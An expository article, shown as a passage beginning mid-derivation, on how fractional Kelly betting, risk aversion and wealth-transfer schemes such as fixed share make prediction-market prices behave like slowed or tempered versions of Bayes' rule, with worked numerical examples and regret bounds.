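
When all traders use the same λ, putting the adjusted belief into the wealth formula gives

new w_i = w_i × (1 − λ + λ × p_i/m),

where p_i and m are now the probabilities that the trader and the market gave to the outcome that occurred. The new share is a weighted average of the old share, with weight 1 − λ, and the Bayesian posterior, with weight λ.

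This is the same formula as the Soft-Bayes algorithm, which Orseau and colleagues proposed for combining forecasts, with λ as the learning rate. They derived it from an earlier learning algorithm called Prod rather than from betting, and they describe its effect at low rates as "slowing down Bayes".

Betting only part of the Kelly stake limits the loss from a large mistake. A trader who assigned zero probability to the outcome that occurred loses all her wealth if she bets the full Kelly stake, but keeps 80 per cent of it if λ is 0.2. Raising each probability to a power below 1 also slows Bayes' rule, but she would still lose everything.

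The cost is a weaker guarantee against the best trader. Because the logarithm curves downwards, ln(1 − λ + λx) is at least λ × ln x. In every round, then, the logarithm of trader i's wealth share rises by at least λ times the amount by which the market's log loss exceeds hers. She can't end up with more than all the wealth, so over any sequence of outcomes

L − L_i ≤ (1/λ) × ln(1/w_i),

where L is the market's total log loss, L_i is hers, and w_i is her starting share. The table shows this bound for 100 traders with equal wealth, along with the effect of one bet on Ann, who starts with 50 of the 100 dollars that she and Ben own.

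| Fraction of Kelly stake | Ann's wealth if the event occurs | Ann's wealth if it does not | Bound on regret with 100 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.71 dollars | 30.77 dollars | 4.6 nats |
| 1/2 | 67.86 dollars | 40.38 dollars | 9.2 nats |
| 1/5 | 57.14 dollars | 46.15 dollars | 23.0 nats |

In return, a market with a suitable λ can compete with the best fixed mixture of its traders, which full Kelly bettors can't guarantee. Orseau and colleagues prove that with N traders who start with equal wealth, the regret against every such mixture over T rounds is at most

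2√(T × N × ln N) + ln N.

The best λ for this bound is close to √(ln N/(TN)). Suppose tosses alternate between heads and tails, and one trader always gives heads a probability of 0.9 while the other always gives it 0.1. Over 10,000 tosses, a full Kelly market falls about 5,100 nats behind a constant forecast of 0.5. The Soft-Bayes bound on this shortfall is 236 nats, but it requires a λ of about 0.006, which weakens the guarantee against either single trader from 0.7 nats to 118.

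With 100 traders and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a weak guarantee of nearly 4,300 nats. Orseau and colleagues have a sharper version. Under the square root, it replaces the N outside the logarithm with the number of traders who forecast best in at least one round. When stubborn traders bet on a yes-or-no event, only the most optimistic and the most pessimistic can forecast best, so this number is two. The bound falls to about 620 nats, including the smaller terms.

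Choosing λ well requires knowing in advance how long the market will run and whether one trader or a mixture will forecast best. Orseau and colleagues suggest running copies of the algorithm with rates of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and combining their forecasts by ordinary Bayesian updating. For 10,000 rounds, this takes 14 copies, and the combination's total log loss is at most ln 14, or about 2.6 nats, higher than the best copy's.

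### When every belief is wrong

If a coin is fair and two equally wealthy traders bet on it, the first may believe the probability of heads is 1/3 and the second that it is 2/3. At full Kelly, each head doubles the second trader's wealth relative to the first's, and each tail halves it. Since they are equally wrong, chance alone decides who is ahead. After 100 tosses, heads can easily outnumber tails by ten, which makes the second trader about a thousand times richer than the first. The price is usually near 1/3 or 2/3, and in the long run its average log loss is 0.059 nats per toss higher than that of a steady forecast of 0.5.

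When λ is 0.2, the losing trader recovers. If the second trader owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.67, and the first trader bets as if she believed the probability was 0.60. That is closer to the true probability than the price is, so she gains wealth on average. The price now typically stays within about six percentage points of 0.5, and its extra log loss falls to roughly 0.006 nats per toss.

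Exact ties like this one are unusual. Usually one hypothesis is closest to the truth, and a Bayesian becomes certain of it. *Market selection and learning under model misspecification* (Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani, 2023) shows that a mixture of hypotheses can forecast better. It also notes that the wealth dynamics of fractional Kelly markets are mathematically the same as the Soft-Bayes algorithm and a habit known as under-reaction.

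A trader under-reacts when, after each outcome, she moves the weights on her hypotheses only a fraction α of the way to the Bayesian posterior. She can still bet full Kelly on the resulting forecast. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, cites extensive experimental evidence that people update this way, and asks whether doing so would put them at a disadvantage in a market.

He proves that, for every sequence of outcomes, an under-reacting trader never vanishes against an equally patient Bayesian who has the same hypotheses and sees the same outcomes. With log utility, two equally likely hypotheses and an α of 0.2, an under-reacting trader who starts as rich as the Bayesian always has at least 1/32 as much wealth as the Bayesian. If one of the hypotheses is true, both traders learn it and survive.

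The under-reacting trader can also drive the Bayesian out of the market. In Massari's example, the hypotheses give an event probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, and the true probability is 0.5. The Bayesian becomes certain of 0.4, the closer of the two. The under-reacting trader can't settle there if α is small enough. When her forecast is near 0.4, moving it a fraction α of the way towards 0.7 brings it closer to the truth if α is below 2/3. At an α of 0.2, her forecast keeps moving but stays mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Her advantage is roughly 0.016 nats a round, enough to double her wealth relative to the Bayesian's about every 45 rounds.

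One objection is that the Bayesian should have considered the values between 0.4 and 0.7. Massari replies that a longer list slows learning when one of the original hypotheses is true, that some kinds of model are hard to combine into a new one, and that a Bayesian who is certain the truth is on her list sees no reason to extend it. The first reply applies only when one of the original hypotheses is true. If the truth is 0.5, a Bayesian with an even prior over all probabilities has an extra log loss of about 3 nats after 1,000 rounds, while the under-reacting trader has lost nearly 5 and will go on losing at the same rate. The under-reacting trader beats a Bayesian with a short list of wrong hypotheses, but not one whose hypotheses include the truth.

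Slower updating also helps less when the outcomes depend on one another. Bottazzi and colleagues simulated a market with a Bayesian, an under-reacting trader, a trader who averaged the under-reacting trader's last ten forecasts, and one who updated on only the most recent outcome. The two hypotheses put the event's probability at 0.3 and 0.8. When outcomes were independent and the true probability was 0.6, the trader who averaged forecasts ended up with nearly all the wealth. In another run, the event had a 75 per cent chance if it had occurred in the previous round and a 15 per cent chance otherwise. The trader who used only the most recent outcome came to dominate the market in fewer than 100 rounds, because that outcome was the most useful evidence and the slower traders reacted too late.

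### Prices that follow recent outcomes

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation of 100 stubborn traders with λ set to 0.2. Over 150 rounds, the observed frequency of the event settled towards its true probability of 0.5, but the price kept fluctuating. The price closely matched a discounted frequency, in which the weight of each past outcome shrinks by a factor of 0.96 every round. An outcome loses half its weight in 17 rounds, and the total weight of all past outcomes never exceeds that of 25 new ones.

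They chose 0.96 by hand to fit the curve. The wealth formula shows why a discount of this kind works. When all traders use the same λ and keep their beliefs fixed,

new price = m + k × (outcome − m), with k = λ × (variance of beliefs) / (m × (1 − m)).

Here the outcome is 1 or 0, m is the old price of "yes", and the variance weights each belief by wealth. At full Kelly, wealth concentrates around the observed frequency and the variance keeps shrinking. After t rounds k is about 1/t, so the price is an ordinary average of all past outcomes. At a λ of 0.2, traders with more extreme beliefs keep more of their wealth, so k stays larger. A discount of 0.96 corresponds to a k of 0.04, so at a price of 0.5 the wealth-weighted standard deviation of beliefs is about 0.22. It would be 0.29 if wealth were spread evenly over all beliefs.

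Beygelzimer and colleagues' plot of the traders' wealth is consistent with this. After 69 successes in 150 rounds, wealth was much more evenly spread than the Bayesian posterior for that record. They found that no posterior based on fewer observations matched the wealth distribution precisely, so a fractional Kelly market doesn't behave exactly like a Bayesian who has seen less evidence.

### Does the average price reach the truth?

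If the price fluctuates around the true probability, an observer might recover that probability by averaging prices over a long period. Kets, Pennock and colleagues concluded in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014) that this works when traders make small bets. They simulated two traders with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8. When the true probability was 0.6 and both traders bet full Kelly, the one who believed 0.8 took all the wealth and the price went to 0.8. When both bet a hundredth of the Kelly stake, both survived and the average price was 0.6. The average also appeared to match every other true probability the researchers tried between 0.3 and 0.8.

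Kets and colleagues conjectured that the match becomes exact as the fraction staked approaches zero. They argued that the market is more accurate when inaccurate traders survive, because the errors in the two wrong beliefs can offset each other.

Bottazzi and Giachini found that for both traders to survive, the truth must lie between their beliefs, and each must gain wealth on average when the other owns almost everything. If their beliefs are 0.3 and 0.8 and the truth is 0.6, both survive when they bet the same fraction of the Kelly stake and that fraction is below about 0.85. The price then never settles, and over unlimited time it comes arbitrarily close to each belief again and again.

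They also showed that, apart from special cases, the average price differs from the truth even in the long run. For neither trader to gain on the other indefinitely, the logarithms of their wealth must grow at the same average rate. When stakes are tiny, this growth is almost the same as expected profit, which is zero for both traders only if the price equals the truth. With larger stakes, volatility also slows growth. It slows it more for the trader whose belief is further from the price, because that trader makes more volatile bets, so the average price shifts towards the other trader's belief.

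To find out why the simulations had suggested otherwise, Bottazzi and Giachini repeated them with a million independent runs for each true probability. In many cases, the average price at a hundredth of the Kelly stake differed from the true probability by more than chance could explain. Kets and colleagues had averaged prices over the last 10,000 rounds of each run. Successive prices are strongly correlated, so these averages varied widely between runs, and the confidence intervals were too wide to detect the error. The error is small at this fraction; a rough calculation gives an average price of about 0.399 when the true probability is 0.4.

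The conjecture itself was right. A companion paper, *Wealth and Price Distribution by Diffusive Approximation in a Repeated Prediction Market* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2016), replaced the rounds of betting with a continuous random process that approximates them accurately when bets are small. As the fraction of the Kelly stake that traders bet goes to zero, the price, and not just its average, converges to the true probability.

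But this limit describes extremely cautious traders. A hundredth of the Kelly stake corresponds to a gamma between about 75 and 120. In an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, at most 6 per cent of participants had a gamma above 1.37. Bottazzi and Giachini found much larger errors at half or quarter Kelly, which gamblers do use. Tiny stakes also make the market slow to adjust. With 100 equally rich traders, the bound on regret against the best trader rises from 4.6 nats at full Kelly to 460 nats at a hundredth of Kelly.

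The average price can be further from the true probability than one of the traders' beliefs. In Bottazzi and Giachini's example, the true probability is 0.2, one trader believes it is 0.1, the other believes it is 0.32, and both stake 96 per cent of the Kelly amount. The average price is 0.319, an error of 0.119, whereas the first trader's error is 0.1.

The same price is slightly closer to the truth than either belief when measured by relative entropy, at 0.0355 nats compared with 0.0360 and 0.0444. Bottazzi and Giachini prove that this always holds when both traders survive. Relative entropy is the more relevant measure because it determines how fast a Kelly bettor gains or loses wealth. The result supports a limited form of Kets and colleagues' claim, because the survival of a less accurate trader improves the average price but doesn't make it correct.

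### How much should a trader defer to the price?

A trader who doesn't know which fraction to use can learn it from her results. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest treating her own belief and the market price as two experts. To do this, she can split her money into two accounts, betting full Kelly on her own belief with one and leaving the other in cash. Holding cash has the same effect as betting as if the market price were her belief, since a trader who agrees with the price expects to gain nothing from a bet.

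Suppose Ann puts 25 dollars in each account and the price is 0.35. If the event occurs, her betting account grows to 42.86 dollars and now holds 63 per cent of her money, so her next bet is 63 per cent of the full Kelly stake. If the event doesn't occur, the account falls to 15.38 dollars and her next bet is 38 per cent of the full Kelly stake. Her wealth can never fall below the 25 dollars in cash, and it is always at least half of what she would have had if she had put all 50 dollars in the betting account.

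A half-Kelly bettor starts the same way but evens out the two accounts after every round. After a win, Ann transfers 8.93 dollars from the betting account to cash. She still defers to the market as much as before, even though her forecasts have been making money. A Bayesian choosing between the two accounts would defer less after each success. Ann's policy makes sense if she doubts her ability to judge her own record, or suspects that whatever made her right so far may not last. If her belief is better than the price, the policy slows the growth of her wealth.

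Deferring to the market price can also destroy information. Bottazzi and Giachini consider a trader who adopts the last market price as her belief. If she is too small to affect the price, her wealth grows on average in all the cases they computed. But suppose she is one of only two traders and starts with the correct belief of 0.5, while the other trader's belief stays at 0.8. The first price lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and she adopts it as her belief. The next price then lies between that one and 0.8, and as this repeats, the price climbs to 0.8 whatever the outcomes are.

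## When does wealth follow a tempered posterior?

When equally patient traders share one CRRA utility function and plan over many periods, their consumption shares follow Bayes' rule, except that each likelihood is raised to the power 1/gamma. Statisticians call the result a tempered posterior. When gamma is 2, each observation counts as half an observation, and when gamma is 1/2, it counts twice. Traders who plan only one round at a time behave differently, and in the long run their market can look more like one of fractional Kelly bettors.

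### Risk aversion sets the learning rate

Suppose Ann and Ben can buy securities for every possible history h, meaning every sequence of outcomes up to some period t. A CRRA trader gets utility c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) from consuming c, so a little more consumption adds utility at the rate c^(−γ). Under her best plan, the last dollar she spends on each history adds the same expected utility. This gives

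β^t × p_i(h) × c_i(h)^(−γ) = k_i × q(h),

where β is the discount factor, q(h) is today's price for one unit of consumption after h, and k_i is a constant for each trader. Dividing Ann's equation by Ben's removes the price and the discount factor. What remains is

Ann's consumption / Ben's consumption = starting ratio × (p_Ann(h) / p_Ben(h))^(1/γ).

Massari derives this formula in *Price Probabilities*. The power 1/γ is the learning rate. The table shows Ann's share of consumption after one event, if she and Ben start with equal shares and assign the event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1.

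| Gamma | Learning rate | Ann's share if the event occurs | Ann's share if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 97% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 86% | 31% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 71% | 40% |

Cautious traders make smaller bets, so each outcome moves less consumption between them.

Strictly, the formula gives shares of consumption, not of wealth. The two are equal under log utility because everyone consumes the same fraction of her wealth. With a gamma of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, Ann consumes 71 per cent of output after the event but owns about 78 per cent of the wealth. The price is now closer to her belief than to Ben's, so Ben expects higher returns from betting. When gamma is above 1, higher expected returns lead a trader to save less, so Ben consumes a larger fraction of his wealth than Ann does of hers.

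### Traders who look one round ahead

Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, study traders who consume nothing, care only about their wealth after the next bet, and then stake all of it again. If such a trader puts a fraction a(s) of her wealth on outcome s at price m(s), and s occurs, her wealth grows by the factor a(s)/m(s). Her expected utility is highest when

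a(s) = p(s)^(1/γ) × m(s)^(1 − 1/γ) / Z,

where Z makes the fractions add up to one. A Kelly bettor divides her wealth in proportion to her beliefs, so this trader bets like a Kelly bettor whose belief is a(s). Storkey and colleagues call a(s) her effective belief.

The trader bets as if her belief were a geometric mixture of her actual belief and the price, whereas fractional Kelly uses an arithmetic mixture. At a price of 0.35, Ben bets as if his belief were about 0.20 if gamma is 2, and 0.225 if he stakes half Kelly. When gamma is below 1, the price gets a negative weight, and the trader bets as if she disagreed with the price more than she does. At the same price, with a gamma of 1/2, Ann bets as if her belief were 0.81.

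After outcome s, the trader's wealth is multiplied by (p(s)/m(s))^(1/γ)/Z. This would be exact tempering if Z were the same for every trader, but Z depends on the trader's belief. When γ is above 1, Z equals 1 for a trader who agrees with the price and is smaller for one who disagrees, so the trader who disagrees ends up with more wealth than tempering implies, whatever the outcome.

The effect is small over a few rounds. If gamma is 2 and Ann and Ben see one "yes" and one "no", tempering leaves Ann with 62.0 per cent of the wealth in either order. With repeated one-round trading, she has 60.5 per cent if "yes" came first and 62.8 per cent if "no" came first.

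Over many rounds, the difference between the many-period economy and repeated one-round trading can decide who survives. In the earlier example, two traders believe the probability is 0.3 and 0.8, and the truth is 0.6. In the many-period economy, the second trader ends up with all the wealth at any gamma, because her belief is closer to the truth in relative entropy. A gamma of 2 only halves the speed at which this happens. In repeated one-round trading at a gamma of 2, both traders survive, as they do at half Kelly. When the price is close to 0.8, the first trader bets as if he believed 0.57, and he recovers. In the many-period economy he makes similar bets, but he expects high returns from them and saves less, which cancels the advantage.

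### Can cautious traders' prices beat Bayes' rule?

Massari studies how well prices forecast outcomes in the many-period economy when they are rescaled to add up to one. When gamma is 1, the rescaled prices are the Bayesian average of the traders' beliefs. As gamma tends to 0, today's price for a whole sequence of outcomes becomes proportional to the highest probability that any trader gives it, and no longer depends on the starting shares. In this limit, the rescaled prices are the normalised maximum likelihood forecast, Shtarkov's solution for minimising worst-case regret. When gamma is not 1, the probabilities of whole sequences can be inconsistent across horizons, so Massari also rescales the prices of next-period securities, one period at a time.

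In his main example of these one-period prices, two traders start with equal shares. One assigns probability 1/3 to outcome a and the other assigns it 2/3, and the outcomes alternate a, b, a, b without end. In odd rounds the price of a is 1/2. In even rounds the trader who favours a has just gained, so the price is above 1/2, and then b occurs.

| Gamma | Price of a in even rounds | Average log loss per round |
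|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2/3 | 0.896 nats |
| 1 | 5/9 | 0.752 nats |
| 2 | 9/17 | 0.723 nats |

A constant forecast of 1/2 would lose 0.693 nats per round. Over 100 rounds, the prices at a gamma of 2 assign the sequence about 17 times the probability that the Bayesian average does.

The gain comes from the rescaling. When traders with a γ above 1 disagree, they save less than log-utility traders would, which lowers the price of future consumption. After an a in this example, the next two prices add up to only 0.972 once divided by the discount factor, so rescaling raises both. Without rescaling, the prices would fall behind the Bayesian average by at most a constant, which is (γ − 1) × ln N for N traders who start equal, or 0.69 nats here. Each rescaling improves on this, whatever the outcome.

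Massari proves that when every trader's gamma is above 1, normalised prices do at most a constant worse than Bayes on every sequence, and on some sequences their advantage grows without limit. When gamma is below 1, the reverse holds. The advantage keeps growing only while the Bayesian posterior fails to settle on one model. If the posterior settles exponentially fast, as it usually does when one model is closest to the truth, the total difference stays bounded.

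Real traders may also have learning rates above 1. Gjerstad's range of gamma, 0.68 to 0.97, corresponds to learning rates between 1.03 and 1.47, which would make prices overreact slightly.

### Tempering in statistics

Statisticians usually temper a posterior because they suspect that none of their models is right. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated regressions in which ordinary Bayesian updating performed badly because none of the models was right. The models predicted a number from up to 50 variables and assumed that the random noise was equally large everywhere. In the simulated data, only the first four variables mattered. About half the data points, chosen by coin toss, were "easy", with every variable and the outcome exactly zero, while the other half had twice the average noise variance.

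The posterior moved towards models with far too many variables, even though the easy points lie exactly on the correct regression line. Up to about 100 data points, its average squared error was about three times that of the best model. Recovery took much longer when the model allowed 100 variables instead of 50. With a learning rate chosen by Grünwald's Safe Bayes method, the regression needed only about twice as much data as when the model was right, which is reasonable when half the points carry little information.

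Safe Bayes tries a grid of learning rates, from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiment. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and computes the tempered posterior before each observation. It then scores that posterior by the average log loss of the individual models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and selects the rate with the lowest total score.

Grünwald and van Ommen found that scoring the averaged forecast instead, the usual Bayesian choice, picks a rate close to 1 and doesn't fix the problem. In a market, the averaged forecast is the price. If Ann and Ben have equal wealth and the event occurs, the price has a log loss of 1.05 nats, while their own losses average 1.41. A mixture can therefore have a low log loss even when every model in it is poor. In the regressions, the mixture's log loss was low because it was very confident at the easy points, although its predictions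 elsewhere were bad.

Massari cites these experiments as an application of results similar to his, but Grünwald and van Ommen measured squared error, and they say that someone who cares only about log loss should use standard Bayes. In their simulation, standard Bayes had even lower log loss than the best single model. Log loss determines a Kelly bettor's wealth, so the regressions are weak evidence that cautious traders would improve market prices.

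#### When the model is right

If one of the hypotheses is true and the prior is sensible, tempering gives the evidence too little weight. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads with probability 0.8, with equal priors, and 20 tosses give 16 heads. Bayes' rule gives the biased coin a posterior of 0.98, while a learning rate of 1/2 gives it only 0.87.

This matches Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, where Safe Bayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct. In a second experiment with a fixed set of 50 variables, Safe Bayes did better even though the model was correct. They traced this to the prior, under which effects would typically be much larger than those in the data. When they drew the true effects from the prior, standard Bayes did at least as well as any other method.

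McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that, with enough data, forecasts at all learning rates within a fixed positive range become practically identical if the posterior concentrates around the best available parameter. This holds for wrong models too, so tempering can't repair a forecast whose best available model is itself badly calibrated. Tempering could still improve forecasts when the sample is small or the posterior doesn't concentrate, and both conditions held in the regressions with easy points.

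### Choosing the learning rate

The methods for choosing a rate give very different answers. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) compared five of them in a simulated regression, with and without an important variable missing from the model. Safe Bayes and a form of cross-validation based on squared error chose rates that settled near a constant. When the variable was missing, cross-validation based on log loss chose a rate that shrank roughly as 1/n with n observations. At such a rate, the data never count for more than a fixed number of observations, so the posterior never becomes certain. Some methods also had a fixed chance of choosing an infinite rate, which puts all the weight on the best-fitting parameter.

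Ray and colleagues identify 1/√n as a critical threshold. At that rate, 10,000 observations count as 100, and the prior pulls the average estimate away from the best fit by about as much as sampling noise does.

Much of the recent work aims to measure uncertainty about parameters accurately, which is a different goal from forecasting well. When the model is wrong, a Bayesian's 95 per cent interval may contain the best parameter value much less than 95 per cent of the time. A learning rate below 1 widens the intervals, but *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that one number generally can't correct them for every parameter at once. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, gives a formula for a compromise. One version of the formula never gives a higher rate than an established method, which makes overly narrow intervals less likely.

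Another proposal is to choose the learning rate that makes data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that this fails in a standard linear regression. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same result at every learning rate. If it is unknown and the prior is a common uninformative one, the result, and therefore the chosen rate, doesn't depend on the data. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) treats the rate as another unknown to infer, and observes that existing methods differ partly because they serve different goals.

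In a market, the rate reflects how much risk the traders like to take. Nobody chooses it, so it would match a statistician's recommendation only by coincidence.

### Two ways of slowing Bayes' rule

Large mistakes have very different effects under tempering and fractional Kelly betting. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth, and one gives a probability of 0.5 to the outcome that occurs. The table shows the other trader's share of the wealth afterwards for different probabilities she could have given that outcome.

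| Her probability | Bayes' rule | Tempered, rate 1/2 | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 31% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 12% | 26% |
| One in a million | 0.0002% | 0.14% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

Under tempering, a trader who gave the actual outcome zero probability still loses everything, while a trader who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount keeps at least 1 − λ of her wealth. Orseau and colleagues cite this difference as a reason to prefer their update to a slowed version of exponential weights, which is equivalent to tempering under log loss.

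The two also weight past outcomes differently. Tempering gives old and new outcomes equal weight, so their order doesn't matter. At half Kelly, later outcomes count for more, so Ann has 58 per cent of the wealth after a "yes" and then a "no", but 60 per cent after a "no" and then a "yes".

For the same reason, tempering is much less useful when every belief is wrong. If a coin is fair and two traders believe the probability of heads is 1/3 and 2/3, evidence still accumulates at any fixed learning rate. By a rough calculation for 10,000 tosses, normalised prices with γ = 2 gain about 26 nats over the Bayesian average, while fractional Kelly betting with λ = 0.2 gains roughly 500 nats.

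Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, consider traders who plan over many periods and whose beliefs are arithmetic mixtures of their own view and a market consensus. With log utility, this amounts to fractional Kelly betting. If at least two traders with opposite biases give the consensus enough weight, the traders' consumption shares never settle, and the consensus forecasts better than the most accurate trader's own view. Dindo and Massari find that when the consensus is based on rescaled prices, both results hold under weaker conditions if traders are more risk-averse.

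## How can a market follow a best trader who changes?

Gail always gives heads a probability of 0.9, and Hal always gives it 0.1. They start with 50 dollars each, and a coin lands heads 100 times in a row. Each head multiplies the ratio of Gail's wealth to Hal's by nine, so she ends up with 9^100 times as much money as he has, a number with 96 digits. If money came only in whole cents, Hal would have nothing left after five tosses. If the coin then starts landing tails every time, Hal needs another 100 tosses to catch up with Gail, and for most of them the price of heads stays close to 0.9.

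Now suppose that after every payout, 1 per cent of each trader's wealth passes to the other. During the run of heads, Hal's wealth stops falling at about 1.12 dollars, because the money he receives from Gail replaces what he loses to her. He then has 10 dollars after the first tail, 50 after the second and 89 after the third. Over the 200 tosses, the price's total log loss is 28 nats, compared with 241 without the transfer. A forecaster who copied Gail for the first half and Hal for the second would have had a loss of 21 nats.

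### The fixed-share algorithm

This method is called fixed share, and Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced it for combining expert forecasts. Each round has two steps. In the first, the payout updates the wealth shares by Bayes' rule as usual, which leaves trader i with a share v_i. In the second step, every trader gives up a fraction α of her wealth, which the other N − 1 traders divide equally:

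new w_i = (1 − α) × v_i + α × (1 − v_i)/(N − 1).

*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) uses a version in which every trader pays the same percentage of her wealth into a pool, which is then split equally, so each gets a little of her own money back. The two versions are the same apart from a slight difference in the rate. For Gail and Hal, passing on 1 per cent is equivalent to paying 2 per cent into a pool and splitting it.

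With no tax, the market follows Bayes' rule. With a tax of 100 per cent, all traders start each round equally rich, so the price is always the plain average of their beliefs, regardless of how accurate each trader has been. Fixed share lies between these extremes. At low rates, a trader's share can't fall below α/(N − 1), so she can recover quickly when her forecasts become good.

### Every sequence of traders as a hypothesis

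Fixed share still follows Bayes' rule, but with a larger set of hypotheses. In an ordinary market, each hypothesis says that one particular trader is the one to follow in every round. The larger set has one hypothesis for every possible sequence of traders, such as "follow Gail for 100 rounds, then Hal". With 10 traders and 1,000 rounds, there are 10^1,000 sequences.

The prior treats the sequence as random. The first trader is equally likely to be any of the N. After each round, the sequence stays with the same trader with probability 1 − α and otherwise moves to one of the others, chosen with equal probability. A particular sequence with k switches over T rounds therefore has the prior

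(1/N) × (α/(N − 1))^k × (1 − α)^(T − 1 − k).

Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model. The identity of the best trader is a hidden state that changes at random, and only the outcomes are visible. To forecast the next outcome, a Bayesian needs only the probability that each trader is currently the best, not the probabilities of whole sequences of traders. Under fixed share, the wealth shares are those N probabilities. The payout updates them on the latest outcome, and the transfer allows for the chance that the best trader has just changed.

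As with a fixed trader, the regret against any sequence is at most the logarithm of one over its prior. For a sequence with k switches, this is

ln N + k × ln(N − 1) + k × ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) × ln(1/(1 − α)).

The best choice of α is k/(T − 1), the actual frequency of switches. The last two terms then equal (T − 1) × H(α), where H(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α) is the binary entropy in nats. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008), an earlier version of Koolen and de Rooij's paper, credits this bound to Herbster and Warmuth. For Gail and Hal, the bound is 7.3 nats, and their market's regret was 7.1.

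With 10 traders, 1,000 rounds and 3 switches, fixed share's regret bound is about 29 nats. Identifying the first trader accounts for 2.3 nats, identifying the three later ones for 6.6, and not knowing when the switches will come for the remaining 20.4. A Bayesian who gave an equal prior to each of the roughly 1.2 trillion sequences with exactly three switches would have a regret of at most 27.8 nats. Fixed share tracks only ten numbers, and its bound is just 1.5 nats higher.

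In learning theory, tracking regret is regret against the best sequence with a limited number of switches. Ordinary regret is the case with no switches, as *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) points out. Log loss again gives a much better guarantee than losses that aren't mixable. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, fixed share's tracking regret is of order k × ln(NT) for mixable losses and √(Tk × ln(NT)) for other bounded losses. Ignoring constants, these are 28 and 166 in the example with three switches.

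### What the transfer costs when nothing changes

If the best trader never changes, the transfer keeps moving money to traders with worse forecasts. The bound is then ln N + (T − 1) × ln(1/(1 − α)), which grows by roughly α every round. At a transfer rate of 1 per cent, the second term is 10 nats after 1,000 rounds and 100 nats after 10,000, whereas a market without transfers has a constant bound of ln N. The loss in Gail and Hal's market is close to this bound. The price never rises above 0.891, however long the run of heads, and the market loses 0.010 nats more per toss than Gail does.

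The table shows the bound for 10 traders and 1,000 rounds under different transfer rates. The last three rows use Koolen and de Rooij's results for rates that don't need tuning in advance.

| Transfer rate | Bound if the best trader never changes | Bound with three changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 nats | No useful bound |
| 0.03% | 2.6 nats | 33.5 nats |
| 0.3% (the best rate for three changes) | 5.3 nats | 29.3 nats |
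| 3% | 32.8 nats | 49.8 nats |
| Falls slowly, as about 1/t in round t | 10.2 nats | 37.8 nats |
| Falls quickly, as about 1/(t × (ln t)²) | 3.3 nats | 42.5 nats |
| Learned from the outcomes | 6.5 nats | 33.8 nats |

A rate ten times too high causes a much larger loss than one ten times too low, but any constant rate eventually causes a large loss. At 0.03 per cent, a million rounds without a change raise the bound to about 300 nats, while the quickly falling rate still has a bound of 3.3. Its rates add up to a finite total, so its prior leaves a positive chance that the current best trader will stay the best forever.

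The quickly falling rate is a simplified form of the switch distribution, which Tim van Erven and co-authors designed for choosing between statistical models. A simple model often forecasts better at first, and a more complex one does better later. By then, ordinary Bayesian updating has given the simple model much more weight, so the mixture is slow to shift to the complex one. Koolen and de Rooij report that the switch distribution avoids this delay and still settles on the true model, if there is one, as data accumulate.

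The method in the last row gives α its own prior. Paul Volf and Frans Willems published it in 1998 for data compression. It adds at most ln 2 + ½ ln T to the regret of fixed share with the best constant rate, or 4.1 nats over 1,000 rounds. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms*, explains that this is the added regret from estimating the bias of a coin, because each round either contains a switch or doesn't. The exact calculation takes time proportional to T², so later researchers used a limited set of candidate rates. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) similarly runs fixed share at several rates and combines the results with Hedge, for an investor who must decide whether to follow a forecast, ignore it or bet against it.

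Before choosing a rate, a forecaster can check past records to see whether switching would have helped. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) calculates how much loss per round the best sequence with a few switches would have saved over the best fixed forecaster. The saving was 0.284 on artificial data built to contain switches, but only between 0.0005 and 0.0014 on four real data streams. On the real streams, no algorithm, including fixed share at a rate of 2 per cent, beat the best fixed forecaster. When the researchers divided each of these streams into four segments, the same forecaster led in all four. Four streams are too few to show that changes of leader are rare in general, but they do show that a market can incur extra loss by allowing for switches that never happen.

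### Where the money should go

Fixed share treats every trader as equally likely to be the next leader. If the same few traders keep returning to the top, the market incurs extra loss each time it has to find one of them again. Yoav Freund posed the problem of avoiding this loss, and Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, solved it by dividing the transferred money according to how rich each trader was in the past. Their main version weights the division of wealth from d rounds ago in proportion to 1/d. A trader who was once rich therefore stays much richer than one who never was, and she recovers faster.

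They tested this with 20,000 experts over 1,400 rounds, using squared error. The best expert changed every 200 rounds but was always one of the same three. Without sharing, the algorithm learned to follow the first expert and stayed with it. Fixed share recovered at about the same speed after every change, while the new method recovered faster whenever an earlier leader returned. In another experiment, two experts alternated, one leading for 200 rounds at a time and the other for 50. Fixed share did worse than no sharing because the short stretches ended before the second expert had gained enough weight.

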